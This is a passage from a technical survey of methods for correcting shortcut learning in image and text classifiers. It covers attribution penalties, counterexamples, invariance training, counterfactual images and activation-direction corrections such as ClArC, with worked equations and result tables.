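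$$\mathrm{EPG}=\frac{\sum_{h,w}M_{hw}\,A^{+}_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w}A^{+}_{hw}} .$$

$M$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and $A^+$ is the positive part of the attribution map. Because the loss uses a ratio, the network can't improve it by shrinking all its attributions equally. The loss also doesn't require the attributions to fill the box, so the network can ignore any background inside it. Results hardly changed when the researchers enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, whereas a loss that rewards filling the box did much worse.

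Penalising input gradients takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate a gradient that was itself computed through the whole network. Rao and colleagues found that applying the loss at a middle layer instead of the input made training 1.7 times as fast and improved the pixel-level maps nearly as much. When a picture contained several kinds of object, they also saved time by correcting the explanation for only one, chosen at random, at each step.

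Adding boxes to 25 PASCAL images, 1% of the training set, raised the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23 percentage points and barely reduced classification performance. This mainly shows that the maps changed, because the training loss and the evaluation use the same quantity. The team's test on bird photographs is better evidence of whether the network's decision rule changed. The training pictures all showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while the test pictures mixed birds and backgrounds. With boxes on 1% of the training images, accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%. The correction helped, but the network still misclassified almost half of these birds.

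### When a penalty suppresses valid features

A mask specifies which feature the penalty suppresses. Without one, an ordinary penalty on all the weights can favour the confounder. In the linear example, if the penalty with $\lambda=1$ applied to both squared weights instead of only the decoy's, the weights would be 0.29 on the real feature and 0.36 on the decoy. If the penalty used absolute values instead of squares, the real feature's weight would be zero at every penalty strength, because the decoy predicts more per unit of weight.

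In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied this problem for linear models whose inputs are already meaningful features. They distinguish known concepts, which an expert has confirmed as relevant, from unknown concepts, which are relevant but unidentified. When a program extracts features from data, the unknown concepts are mixed with shortcuts.

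The study compared four penalties. L1 sums the absolute weights of the unconfirmed features, and L2 sums their squared weights. EYE combines the two to favour known concepts. Causal effect regularisation is an L2 penalty that is stronger for features with a small estimated effect on the outcome.

In one experiment, the outcome depended on two known concepts and two unknown ones:

$$Y=4C_1-0.5\,C_2+U_1+2U_2 .$$

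During training, the shortcut was $S=-0.5\,C_2+U_1+2U_2$, so $4C_1+S$ predicted the outcome perfectly. In the test data, $S$ was random. After rescaling all features to the same variance, using the unknown concepts requires weights of 1 and 2, while using the shortcut requires a single weight of about 2.3. The L1 penalty sums the absolute weights, giving 3 for the unknown concepts and 2.3 for the shortcut, so it favours the shortcut. The L2 penalty sums their squares, giving 5 and 5.25, and is lowest when the model uses roughly half of each. Hong's trained models followed this pattern. All four penalties worked when the shortcut overlapped only with known concepts, but only causal effect regularisation worked here.

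That success depended on information that the other penalties were not given. The researchers set the estimated effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which amounts to giving the penalty an expert's mask. The result supports targeted penalties like RRR, at least when the model is linear and the mask is correct, but it does not show that a program could find the shortcut by estimating effects.

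In another experiment, they varied the correlation between the unknown concept and the shortcut during training. The table gives some of the mean squared errors on test data in which the two were unrelated.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
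| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

The training error was practically zero in every case, so it was no help in detecting failures on the test set. At the highest correlation, the test error with L2 was six times as large as without a penalty. L1 did better than one would expect from the general argument against it and failed only in the last row.

Hong and colleagues also present a proof that L2 can only reduce the shortcut's weight, but their argument holds for certain combinations of features and not for each weight separately. L2 can make a model rely more on a shortcut. For example, if a valid feature predicts the outcome perfectly and the shortcut is a noisy copy of it, a model without a penalty ignores the shortcut. L2 moves some weight onto the copy because two small weights have a lower sum of squares than one large weight.

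The damage also appeared on real text, in a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The researchers had arranged the training data so that contradictions contained words like "not". Penalties stronger than 0.01 reduced the model's use of these words but also made its predictions worse. They pushed the weights of unknown concepts towards zero while the shortcut's weights still varied. Unknown concepts may be the most interesting ones to a scientist, since they include any sign of disease that nobody has described yet.

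When Hong and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small neural network and penalised its first layer, the methods failed even when the shortcut overlapped only with known concepts. Later layers can amplify a signal that the first layer has made small.

### Penalising gradients over a range of inputs

RRR checks the gradient only at the training examples, so it misses a rule like the one in the earlier agar example, where the answer switches at a brightness of 0.5 and the training images lie at 0.2 and 0.8. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by looking for the largest gradient within a range of changes $\xi$ to the masked region:

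$$L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\| .$$

The mask $m$ is 1 on irrelevant parts, and $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. In the agar example, the search would find the steep change at 0.5 if $\epsilon$ were at least 0.3. If the gradient in the masked region never exceeds $\delta$ within the range, a change of size $\epsilon$ there can move the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. The penalty therefore constrains the network's reliance on the masked region as well as the map, but only for changes within the range.

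Finding the true maximum is impractical for a deep network, so the method, R4, has three versions. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step. Both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 calculates an upper limit by passing a whole interval of input values through the network, which takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. This limit is always too high, and often far too high for large networks.

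The table compares the methods on Decoy MNIST and on skin lesion photographs in which about half of the benign cases have coloured patches. "Worst group" is the network's lowest accuracy on any group of test images.

| Training method | Decoy MNIST, worst group | Skin lesions, average | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.4% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| RRR | 85.4% | 72.5% | 63.0% |
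| Output bounds plus RRR (Heo and colleagues) | 88.1% | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 85.4% | 71.5% |

R4 has a clear advantage on the digits. On the lesions, Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across runs, so its lead over the older method is unreliable. R4 also worked on film reviews. The researchers had put "spielberg" in front of every positive training review and "jonah" in front of every negative one, then inserted the two names at random in the test reviews. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% without correction, 64.7% with RRR and 83.0% with Adv-R4. On the sugar beet leaves, Cert-R4 reached 82.3%, compared with 64.8% for RRR.

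On the lesions, RRR's penalty again suppressed valid features, this time in a deep network with masks. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 11 points, but average accuracy fell by almost 10. Ghitu and colleagues calculated how far the network's input gradients could vary when the image changed. RRR reduced this range by more than 99% in the masked patches and by about as much in the rest of the image, so the network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patches.

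The researchers suspect that the older methods owe part of their accuracy to weight decay, which smooths the network everywhere regardless of the masks. Removing some of the masks from the Decoy MNIST training data, with other settings unchanged, hardly affected these methods' accuracy, but it fell quickly when the researchers changed the amount of weight decay. On a harder dataset of skin images with planted squares, using fewer masks did reduce accuracy somewhat. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST and failed only when there were no masks at all, which is better evidence that it was using the expert's information. However, its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added or removed network layers, so users may have to tune it again for each new design.

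Ghitu and colleagues also made the masks inaccurate on purpose. Enlarging them did the most harm, because they then covered part of the object that the network should use. Shrinking them made little difference. This agrees with what Rao and colleagues found for oversized boxes, since their boxes marked the relevant object and a larger box ruled out less of the image. In both studies, ruling out too little did less damage than ruling out too much, so an expert who is unsure where the leaf ends should leave the doubtful edge unmasked.

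## Revising through the training data

The program can use an expert's mask to change the training data instead of the loss. It copies a training image, alters the part that the expert marked as irrelevant, and keeps the label. A network that relies on the altered part will get some of these copies wrong, so ordinary training pushes it towards other evidence. Because the program never has to differentiate an explanation, the approach works for any classifier that can be retrained.

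### Counterexamples

Teso and Kersting built their original XIL method, CAIPI, on such copies, which they call counterexamples. When the model is right for the wrong reasons, the expert marks the set $\mathcal{C}$ of irrelevant components (words or image patches) to which LIME gives a non-zero weight. For each component in $\mathcal{C}$, the program makes $c$ copies of the input in which only that component differs. It adds the copies to the training set with the original label and refits the model.

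One correction therefore adds $c\cdot|\mathcal{C}|$ examples. The new value of a component can be random, a chosen alternative, or copied from another training example of the same class. The last option does little against a strong confounder, because an inoculated leaf disc would receive the agar of another inoculated disc, and the agar would still predict the label.

Schramowski and colleagues explain why the copies help with a geometric argument. Take a linear classifier $f(x)=w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2+b$ in which only the feature $\phi_1$ is relevant. A support vector machine looks for the smallest weights that satisfy $y\,f(x)\ge 1$ for every training example, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The examples for which $y\,f(x)$ is exactly 1 lie on the margin, and they alone determine the weights. If two counterexamples $\bar x$ and $\bar x'$ made from the same input both lie on the margin, they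 have the same score, so

$$w\cdot\big(\phi(\bar x)-\phi(\bar x')\big)=0 .$$

The two copies differ only in $\phi_2$. The weights must therefore be orthogonal to the irrelevant direction, which means $w_2=0$.

The condition about the margin matters because, without it, a small change to the irrelevant part may reduce the model's reliance on that part without removing it. Suppose the data consists of a positive example at $(1,1)$ and a negative one at $(-1,-1)$. The classifier then gives both features a weight of 0.5. If we add a copy of each example with the sign of $\phi_2$ reversed, the weights become 1 and 0, as the argument predicts. But if the copies only halve $\phi_2$, the weights become 0.8 and 0.4. The originals now score 1.2 and no longer lie on the margin, so $w_2$ need not be zero.

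The effect of counterexamples also depends on the type of model. Teso and Kersting tried CAIPI on the 5 by 5 coloured images, where two rules fit every label. Counterexamples had little effect on a standard support vector machine, which keeps the sum of squared weights small and could keep using both rules. A version that keeps the sum of absolute weights small, which favours rules with few features, moved clearly towards whichever rule the counterexamples supported.

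The main test of CAIPI on a neural network used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Following the design of Decoy MNIST, the researchers put a 4-by-4-pixel patch in a random corner of each picture. The patch's shade revealed the label only in the training set. They simulated a user who marked the patch in every training picture, and they gave the patch a random shade in the counterexamples.

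| | No correction | 1 copy per image | 3 copies | 5 copies | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Test accuracy | 48% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A single copy of each picture provided most of the benefit, and going from three copies to five added nothing, although five copies make the training set six times its original size. The comparison with RRR slightly favors the counterexamples because their shades were random, as in the test pictures, while RRR reached the same accuracy without training on any picture with the wrong shade.

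### Training for invariance

CAIPI fixes its copies before the model is refitted. Heo and colleagues instead look for new changes throughout training, and ask the network to give the right label whatever happens in the masked region. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on irrelevant parts, they minimise

$$\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+m_n\odot\epsilon),y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

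The first term is the ordinary loss $\ell$. The second is the largest loss that any change $\epsilon$ to the masked region can cause, as long as no pixel changes by more than $\kappa$. The R4 penalty from the previous section has a similar form, but it uses the largest gradient instead of the largest loss.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so the team tried three approximations:

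- **Random changes.** The program adds random noise to the masked region of several copies and averages their losses. This is close to CAIPI with fresh copies at every step.
- **Worst-case changes by gradient steps.** Starting from the training image, the program takes seven steps, each of which alters the masked pixels in a direction that raises the loss. The search can get stuck and miss the worst change.
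- **Certified bounds.** As in Cert-R4, the program passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network. This gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each class, and the program trains on the lowest score for the correct class and the highest scores for the others.

Like the limit in Cert-R4, these bounds are pessimistic. Suppose two units both carry the same pixel's value, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculation treats the units as independent and allows anything from −1 to 1. Such errors build up with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend the bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

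The table gives the accuracy on the worst group of test images, averaged over three runs. In the digit images, a decoy fills half of the picture, on a randomly chosen side. It indicates the correct label in the training set but a wrong one in the test set.

| Training method | Decoy digits | Sugar beet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
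| Random changes | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Certified bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Worst-case changes plus penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Certified bounds plus penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Random changes were by far the weakest form of invariance training. They made no difference on the lesion data, where the other methods' results were too close to rank with confidence.

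In the lesion experiment, the correction also made the network miss more malignant lesions. A network that uses the coloured patches to recognise benign lesions tends to call any lesion without a patch malignant. The uncorrected network classified 79.6% of malignant lesions correctly but only 55.9% of benign lesions without a patch. Worst-case training plus the penalty raised accuracy on those benign lesions to 69.6% but lowered accuracy on malignant lesions to 70.4%. Part of the original 79.6% came from the shortcut, so some of that loss was probably unavoidable. A dermatologist might still prefer the uncorrected network's errors, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed cancer.

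Invariance training did not fully remove the patches' influence either. When the team painted over the patches in benign images with their average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after worst-case training and from 98.5% to 81.6% after training with bounds. Both results varied by about 17 points between runs, so they don't establish which method is better. In both cases, either the networks still used the patches or the paint itself disrupted their predictions.

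Heo and colleagues used animal photographs from six classes of Salient-Imagenet, a dataset with masks for irrelevant regions. Noise in those regions lowered accuracy by 8.9 points for the uncorrected network, 6.1 for the penalised one, 3.6 for the one with worst-case training, and 0.8 for the one with both corrections. But on the lesions, worst-case training plus the penalty took seven times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3.5 times for bounds plus the penalty and 2.3 times for the penalty alone.

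### When most of the image is irrelevant

Invariance training gets harder as the irrelevant region grows. Heo and colleagues prove this for random changes in a linear model. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the target $y$ in the training data, while one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the fitted weights are

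$$w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{K+D},\qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{K+D}\ \text{ for each of the } D \text{ features}.$$

With $K=4$ and one irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.8. With 16 irrelevant features it gets 0.2, and the other 0.8 is spread over the confounders. The model can average the 16 confounders, which reduces the variance of their noise to 1/16. The average then predicts $y$ better than the relevant feature, whose noise has a variance of 1/4.

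Stronger noise offsets the effect of a larger $D$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the $D$ in the formula becomes $D/\sigma^2$, so 16 features need a variance of 16 to bring the relevant weight back to 0.8. Giving all $D$ features the same random shift also works, because averaging can't cancel a shared shift. The relevant weight then stays at 0.8 however large $D$ is. For images, this favours replacing the whole background over adding separate noise to each pixel.

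The example does not explain why a network would need a gradient penalty as well, because in a linear model with squared error, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ has exactly the same effect as a gradient penalty of strength $\sigma^2$. Measurements on the decoy digits are more informative. After training with the penalty alone, the median gradient size in the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient in the digit half. The penalty had made the network insensitive to almost everything, including the digit. With certified bounds alone, the gradient in the decoy half was 6.7, or 5% of that in the digit half, so the network responded strongly to the digit but still responded to the decoy.

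Each method thus compensated for the other's weakness. Average accuracy was 72.5% with the penalty alone, 68.1% with the bounds alone and 96.9% with both. Combining worst-case changes with the penalty also gave 96.9%, and varying the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 1.5 changed that result by little more than one percentage point.

### What to put in the masked region

A filler can become a new confounder. If a program covers the source tags in the horse pictures with grey rectangles and leaves all the other pictures alone, grey rectangles appear only with horses, and the network can use them just as it used the tags. Random fillers have no fixed pattern, but a block of noise in a photograph is still easy to recognise. Putting the same fillers into pictures of every class is safer.

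Another option is to add the confounder to images that lack it. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that does this and then fine-tunes the network on the altered images. A dog picture with a source tag is the kind of exception that the PASCAL training data lacked.

As the sugar beet study showed, a network can also react strongly to the filler. Protection against one filler may not extend to another. When Heo and colleagues added weak noise to the backgrounds of the sugar beet test images, the penalised network averaged 71.6% and the network that combined the penalty with worst-case training averaged 69.8%. With noise of much greater variance, the penalised network fell to 56.1% and the combined one to 67.5%.

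*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists swapping the shortcut feature between training samples as one remedy. For the leaf discs, this would mean placing healthy tissue on agar from an inoculated disc, and inoculated tissue on agar from a healthy one. The background would look real and contradict the shortcut, and all of it would change, but a visible seam around the leaf could still reveal the edit.

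### Confounders that cannot be cut out

All of this assumes that the confounder occupies its own part of the image. Confounders such as the sharpness of a photograph, the colour of a tissue stain and the size of an object affect the same pixels as the relevant evidence, so no mask can separate them.

Bender's team met this problem in toxicity tests on rats, which require technicians to count two kinds of ovarian follicle. A primordial follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg, while a growing follicle has more layers and tends to be larger. In a later dataset of 1,507 follicles, a rule based on size alone would classify 82% correctly. Attribution maps of the team's first model did not mark the cell layers, which suggested that something was wrong, but the team couldn't tell from the maps what the model was using.

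To make a counterfactual image, a program alters an image until the classifier assigns it to another class, in this study with a confidence of 0.8. Altering pixels directly usually produces changes too small to see, so the program adjusts a generative model's internal representation of the image, which keeps the result realistic. When the team asked it to turn a primordial follicle into a growing one, the program enlarged the follicle without adding cells.

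Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses counterfactual images to correct the network. An expert compares each original with its counterfactual and decides whether the relevant feature has changed. If only a confounder has changed, the program adds the new image to the training data with the original label. For example, if the counterfactual shows a larger follicle that still has one layer of cells, the program labels it "primordial". The 2023 version also adds images in which the relevant feature changed, with the new label. The expert doesn't need to draw masks or know the confounder in advance.

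*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tests CFKD on five datasets. The scores are accuracies averaged over four groups: each class with and without the confounder.

| Task | Confounder | No correction | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade of a square | Shade of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
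| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue | Hospital, including its staining | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicle type | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect labels for the confounder. But CFKD also had privileged information, because the network that stood in for the expert in these tests was trained on data without the artificial correlation. The 2023 paper acknowledges that anyone with such data should simply train on it. A person gave the feedback only in a test on the squares, and that feedback also improved the model. With random feedback, the model did no better than chance, so the extra images alone did not cause the gain.

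The method depends heavily on its image generator. With three older generators, the tumour classifier scored between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than without correction. Some generators tend to change small features or fail to reach the target class, so the expert never sees the confounder vary.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) later used generated chest radiographs to study a confounder that affects the whole image, the direction of the X-ray beam. Patients with a severe pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) often can't stand, so radiographers image them lying down, with the beam entering from the front. The team trained classifiers on data in which view and effusion were correlated to different degrees, and used a generative model to show each patient from the other view. As the correlation grew, the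 share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%, while a standard measure of performance on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

They then added view-flipped images to the training data. Under the strongest correlation, 11.5% of predictions changed, compared with 59.3% for an untreated classifier in the same experiment. Training and testing used the same kind of generated image, so part of this gain may come from exposure to the generator's output during training. Keeping the original label is also riskier than with a cut-out tag. In a separate check of the generative method, a classifier's predictions matched the original effusion label on only 73% of view-flipped images. Some of the mismatches will be the classifier's mistakes, but in others, flipping the view may also have added or removed the effusion.

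A generator can also learn the confounder. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, linked effusion to the patient's sex in their training data, then trained generators on that data to produce counterfactuals for the missing combinations. When 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had an effusion, the best set of counterfactuals raised the classifier's AUC from 81.8 to 84.3 (50 is chance). When the correlation was perfect, the AUC barely moved, from 50.3 to about 52. The training data then contained no healthy women and no men with an effusion, so the generator had no basis for separating the signs of disease from the signs of sex.

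CFKD still worked on the squares and the smiling faces when the correlation was perfect, probably because its labels came from a judge who already knew the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues instead labelled each image by what they had asked the generator to produce.

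## Revising concepts and internal features

As with the red sports car, an attribution map shows where a network finds its evidence but not which property it uses there. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) use ColorMNIST to demonstrate this problem. In this set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. A small convolutional network classified all the training digits correctly but only 23% of the test digits. It mistook one zero, which had the colour of the training nines, for a nine. Grad-CAM highlighted the strokes of the zero, but these carry both its colour and its shape, so a user who saw the map would have nothing to mask.

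To separate the two, the correction must act on something other than pixels. Researchers can build a network that describes an image using concepts people can name before classifying it, or they can look for the confounder in the internal activations of an ordinary network.

### A rule about colour

Stammer's team built a network that first describes the objects in a picture and then classifies the description:

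1. A module called Slot Attention divides the image's features among ten slots, ideally with no more than one object in each. It predicts each object's shape, size, colour, material and position, which gives a table with one row per object.
2. A Set Transformer, a network that ignores the order of the rows, predicts the class from the table.
3. Integrated gradients score each entry in the table, such as "gray" in the row for a large cube. The slots' attention maps then show where the important objects are.
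4. The user states a rule, such as "never focus on the color", and the program turns it into a mask over the table. The rule can cover one image, one class or the whole dataset.
5. The program retrains the Set Transformer with an attribution penalty on the table.

If a rule excludes something, the penalty is the RRR term applied to table entries instead of pixels. For the rule "not gray", the mask is 1 in every object's "gray" entry and 0 elsewhere. If the user instead states what should matter, the penalty is the squared difference between the explanation and a table that marks the relevant entries.

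The team tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes. Images in the first contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training and validation images. Images in the second contain a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the sphere is always metal in the training and validation images. The third class has no confounder. In the test images, the large cube's colour and the sphere's material vary. CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with confounders. The table gives balanced accuracies, averaged over five runs.

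| Network | Hans3, validation | Hans3, test | Hans7, validation | Hans7, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, uncorrected | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Convolutional, corrected with image masks | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Object table, uncorrected | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Object table, corrected with rules | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

The image masks, which marked the relevant objects, helped on CLEVR-Hans7 but hardly at all on CLEVR-Hans3, where the main confounder is the colour of a relevant object. The object table improved the test results even before any correction, but the network still used the confounders.

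The rules in the last row were the complete, correct definitions of the classes. A scientist who knew these would have less need of a network, so a test that used only the rule "not gray" was more realistic. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied considerably between runs, but losses on the other two classes seem to have offset most of the rule's gain on the first.

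The method also needs a suitable set of concepts. Stammer's team pretrained the Slot Attention module on scenes with labelled attributes, but nobody has a comparable list of attributes for a leaf in the early stages of infection.

### Correcting concepts and prototypes

The object table is one example of a concept-based model, which computes scores for a set of concepts and combines them into a prediction. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, describe such models with the formula

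$$s_y(x)=\sum_j w^{(y)}_j(x)\,c_j(x),$$

where $c_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$ and $w^{(y)}_j(x)$ is its weight for class $y$. A concept bottleneck model learns its concepts from labels that people provide, such as "has wheels". A part-prototype network instead learns small image parts that are typical of each class and checks how closely parts of a new image resemble them. To show the user what a prototype means, the program displays the training image parts that match it best.

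Bontempelli and colleagues propose three steps for correcting such a model. The user first checks whether the model has enough good concepts to determine the correct label. If so, only the weights need correcting, and the user marks the concepts that should not count. If not, the user has to correct the concepts, either by labelling them or by marking the image regions that should not activate them. IAIA-BL, a part-prototype network for medical images, uses region feedback in training by penalising prototypes that respond outside the regions a doctor has marked as relevant.

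Correcting the weights is difficult because the concepts change during training. Suppose that half the images in a class contain a green circle, the other half contain a pink triangle, and all contain a yellow square that is a confounder. Suppose also that the network learns two prototypes per class, and the first is the yellow square. If the user forbids prototype 1, the network can learn the square again as prototype 2.

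The proposed remedy is to store every rejected concept in a memory $M$ and penalise any current concept that resembles one of them:

$$\sum_{c\in M}\sum_j w_j^2\,\kappa(c,c_j).$$

The similarity $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. If prototype 2 has a similarity of 0.9 to the rejected square and a weight of 2, it adds 3.6 to the penalty. A penalty on prototype 1 alone would miss prototype 2. How often two concepts occur together would be too crude a measure of similarity, since wheels and licence plates are different concepts that both appear on cars. Bontempelli and colleagues therefore also compare where in the image the concepts respond. They present this as a proposal, without experiments.

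Prototypes can be as ambiguous as attribution maps, and seeing the image parts that best match them doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. For example, a user who rejects a yellow square prototype because of its colour may also remove a useful shape.

### A confounder as a direction

Most networks have no named concepts, but each layer turns an image into a list of activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If a confounder shifts these points in a consistent direction, a program can correct the network along that direction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced this approach as class artifact compensation (ClArC).

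The program needs examples with and without the confounder, preferably from the same class so that the direction does not also capture the difference between classes. The simplest estimate is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Let $v$ be this direction scaled to length 1, and let $z$ be the average activation without the confounder. Projective ClArC replaces each activation $a$ with

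$$a'=a-v\,(v^\top a-v^\top z).$$

This gives every image the same value along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

Suppose a network that classifies skin lesions has a layer with two neurons, and calls a lesion benign whenever the second neuron's activation is above zero. Benign lesions have average activations of $(1,1)$ without a coloured patch and $(4,5)$ with one. The difference is $(3,4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v=(0.6,0.8)$. With $z=(1,1)$, the average without a patch, $v^\top z=1.4$.

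| Lesion | Activations | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Benign with patch | (4, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Malignant | (5, −2) | (5, −2) |
| Malignant with patch | (8, 2) | (5, −2) |

Before the projection, the patch makes the network classify the last lesion as benign. For that lesion, $v^\top a=6.4$, so the projection subtracts $5v=(3,4)$. The network then classifies the lesion correctly without retraining.

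The result is this clean because malignancy and the patch shift the activations in perpendicular directions. If malignancy lowered only the second activation, a malignant lesion without a patch might lie at $(1,-4)$, and the projection would move it to $(3.4,-0.8)$, much closer to the boundary. The more the two directions overlap, the more valid evidence the projection removes.

Augmentative ClArC does the reverse and moves every image to the average value for images *with* the confounder. In the example, all malignant lesions would then lie at $(8,2)$, which the network classifies as benign, so its later layers need retraining. Once every image seems to have a patch, the patch no longer helps predict the label.

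Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, leave the activations alone and penalise the network for responding to changes along $v$. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds the term

$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

In the example, the second activation has the gradient $(0,1)$, so the squared term is $0.8^2=0.64$. Retraining could replace the rule with the score $-0.8a_1+0.6a_2$, which makes the term zero. This score is −0.2 for both benign lesions and −5.2 for both malignant ones, with or without the patch. The layers that produce the activations must stay frozen during retraining, or the confounder could move to a different direction.

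### Finding the right direction

Early versions of ClArC trained a linear classifier to separate activations with and without the confounder, and used its weights as the confounder's direction. But the direction that best separates the two groups is not always the one in which the confounder shifts the activations. Suppose the confounder is a patch that raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, and both contain the same noise. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise, so the classifier's weights point along $(1,-1)$, although the patch shifts the activations along $(1,0)$. Projecting out $(1,-1)$ would leave a shift of $(0.5,0.5)$ whenever the patch is present.

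Dreyer and colleagues measured this error by adding confounders to images and recording how the activations changed. In a VGG network, directions from linear classifiers had a cosine similarity below 0.6 to the true average change, while directions based on the covariance between activations and confounder labels scored above 0.9. The covariance method gives the same direction as subtracting the average activation for images without the confounder from the average for images with it.

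They then compared the corrections on four tasks. They brightened hand radiographs from one age group, hid a message in the least significant bits of skin lesion images, and added a timestamp to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. The fourth confounder occurred naturally in a set of celebrity photographs, where people wearing collars were less likely to be blond. The table gives the VGG network's accuracy on test images with the confounder.

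| Correction | Bone age, brightness | Skin lesions, hidden message | Photographs, timestamp | Blond hair, collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| RRR | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Projective ClArC | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Augmentative ClArC | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

RRR did not help with the brightness confounder, because a mask for brightness has to cover the whole image. These methods represent a confounder as a direction in activation space, so they can handle confounders that can't be isolated with a mask.

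The projection was unreliable. It reduced the VGG network's accuracy on ordinary celebrity photographs from 93.7% to 56.6%, and an EfficientNet's accuracy on unaltered lesion images from 84.2% to 19.7%. RR-ClArC was safer, but it still lowered that EfficientNet's accuracy by 5.5 points. It also lets the user limit the penalty to one class. This is useful because a timestamp is irrelevant to recognising a tench, but the network may need similar features to recognise a digital clock, and a projection removes them for both classes.

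None of these methods can find a direction for the confounder if it matches the label perfectly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that at least one class must contain examples both with and without the confounder. In the sugar beet study, inoculated discs lay only on agar from inoculated plates. Comparing healthy and inoculated discs would have produced a direction that mixed the agar with the disease.

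### Judging internal features

Before correcting a direction, someone has to recognise that it represents a confounder. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) organises this work as a cycle. The user looks for suspicious behaviour, the program locates the confounder in the images, a correction method retrains or edits the network, and the team measures the confounder's remaining effect before starting again. To find suspicious behaviour, the user can cluster attribution maps with SpRAy or inspect individual neurons by viewing the image regions through which each one contributed most to predictions.

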